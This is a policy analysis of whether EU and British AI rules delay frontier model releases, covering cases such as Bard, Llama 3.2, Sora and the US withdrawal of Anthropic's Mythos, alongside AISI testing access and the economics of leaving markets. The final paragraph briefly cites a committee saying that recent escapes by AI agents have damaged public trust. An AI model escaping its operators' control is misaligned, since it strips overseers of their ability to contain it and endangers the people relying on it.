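Google's chatbot Bard is the clearest example of two authorities applying similar law differently. British users could join from March 2023. In June, the Irish Data Protection Commission said Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Google launched Bard in the EU a month later with extra safeguards.

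The 71-day delay to Claude 3 Opus in the EU affected only Anthropic's own app. Developers there could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. The delay therefore mattered less to businesses than one would expect from its length, since a French company could build a product on the model while its employees had no access to the app.

With Llama 3.2, Meta refused to license the image models to people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. It had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It had also recently paused training on Europeans' posts after pressure from the Irish regulator. Other developers were releasing image-processing models in the EU at the time, so the rules did not make such releases impossible. Meta's choice probably reflected its legal position and strategy as well as the law.

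Sora offers the weakest evidence that the AI Act delays releases, because the UK, which does not have the Act, waited 81 days for it, exactly as long as the EU did. A January 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025) listed Sora among several AI products that it said European rules had held up, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

### Limits that came from America

By 2026 the most important restrictions on European access came from the developers and the US government. In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The White House then considered requiring evaluations before release, according to the newsletter AI Central. GovAI lists two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, that were also available only to selected users. Counts of delayed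 public releases do not include these programmes, even though eurozone banks were unable to get Mythos.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Fable. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

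GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. Its data end before the June withdrawal. Even with later data, the study might not count such a withdrawal as a delay, because it compares access in Europe with access in the US, and American customers might have lost access too.

These events weaken Reynolds's argument in one respect. He said that no single country could pass a law on testing before release, but the US got companies to comply with something close to that without a new law. Britain has far less power over companies based in California. Still, it had no AI law to repeal or soften in June, so its restraint in regulating did not protect its access to new models.

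American pressure on European rules is a separate problem. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The EU nevertheless fined X that December and sent its first information requests to model providers in 2026. Britain had already been more cautious. In early 2025, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers had repeatedly delayed a bill requiring companies to give their models to AISI for testing, because they feared a backlash from the new administration. Fear of losing trade or access has therefore already influenced British law, whether or not developers would have left.

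### AISI's early access

The second prediction, about AISI, is harder to test because these arrangements are private. Narayan, the AI minister, told the journalist Paul Sandle in August 2026 that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He said the United States was the only other country with this access.

Britain has this access without a law, and apparently has more of it than the EU has under the AI Act. Supporters of the voluntary system can cite this in its favour, but the reason may be that developers prefer AISI for its longer experience and larger technical staff.

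The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. This is weak evidence that a regulator does not have to drive developers away. The agency does not enforce the AI Act, and AISI could similarly remain separate from a British regulator. But access to a model after its release is less valuable than a test that could change the release.

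If Narayan is right that AISI already sees almost every Western model, a legal duty would add little work for most developers and might make refusals less common. The main drawback would be any loss of the informal cooperation that AISI relies on.

### What a developer would lose by leaving

Leaving a market also costs the developer money. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, with 15% from the EU and 3% from the UK, would lose €3 billion in turnover by leaving the EU and €600 million by leaving the UK.

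| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue lost by leaving | €3 billion | €600 million |
| Maximum fine | €600 million under the AI Act | €800 million, if a British AI law used the cyber bill's 4% ceiling |

This developer would lose five times as much revenue by leaving the EU for a year as it would pay in the largest possible fine. In the UK, the fine would be larger than the lost revenue. Byrne's argument is therefore stronger for a market the size of the EU than for the UK alone.

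However, the fine matters mainly to a company that expects to break the rules. A company willing to comply would compare its British revenue with the cost of testing, and a few weeks of evaluation should cost far less than €600 million. Complying becomes less attractive if dozens of countries each demand their own tests, or if one government can block a release for months.

User numbers also suggest that leaving the EU would be expensive for OpenAI. ChatGPT's search function alone has more than twice as many monthly users there as the UK has people. Many pay nothing, but they could subscribe later, and competitors would gain them if OpenAI left.

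Developers that publish their weights have less to lose from being shut out of the European market, because they may earn little directly from users there. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a scenario in which concern for reputation and market access leads even these developers to release models more responsibly. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 shows that a company can also choose to give up some European users.

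The British government is seeking international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to set common standards. If large markets accepted the same test, a developer could do it once and would gain little by avoiding Britain. But the G20 includes the US and China, and an agreement could take far longer than the few months between new models.

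### What a delay costs and protects

Late access is a particular problem for cybersecurity. Smith gives the example of a flaw that OpenAI's tools helped find in October 2026. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. CEPS cites the consultancy PwC's assessment that the time between a model's release and its use in attacks shrank dramatically in 2025. A British hospital waiting for a new model may therefore be defending itself with older tools against attackers who already have the new one.

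The effect depends on whether the developer delays the release everywhere or only in the country with the rule. If a test in London leads the developer to fix a weak safeguard before a worldwide launch, hospitals in every country benefit. But if the developer launches in the US and not in Britain, British hospitals can't use the model, while attackers abroad can still use it against them.

A local delay can still protect the product's own users. One of Ritchie's examples in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* is models that start sexual conversations with children, and keeping such a model out of British homes would prevent some of that harm. His other examples, such as help with hacking a bank or making a biological weapon, cross borders easily. Ritchie argues that only developers can mitigate these harms. This is a good reason to require safeguards from them, but if a developer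 withheld the model from Britain instead, the country would get little protection against attackers abroad.

Giving selected organisations a model first can avoid part of the trade-off. Project Glasswing gave some defenders time to find and fix flaws before a wider release, and CEPS sees this approach as a possible norm for models with dangerous capabilities. European banks and hospitals would benefit only if they were selected. A testing rule could allow such early access while delaying the public release.

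Open-weight models reduce both the harm and the benefit of delaying access to new models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 made good substitutes easier to obtain and shortened any advantage the US could gain by withholding models. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so many people who can download the model can't use it on their own equipment. A well-funded criminal group might be able to run it, and a British company could use the online version while it waited for an American model.

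For most businesses, a few weeks' delay probably does little harm because they can keep using the previous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but those gains depend on companies using AI widely over a decade rather than on getting each model the day it is released. The committee also argues that companies and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that the agents' recent escapes have damaged that trust. A test that prevented another escape could speed up adoption even if it delayed the model.
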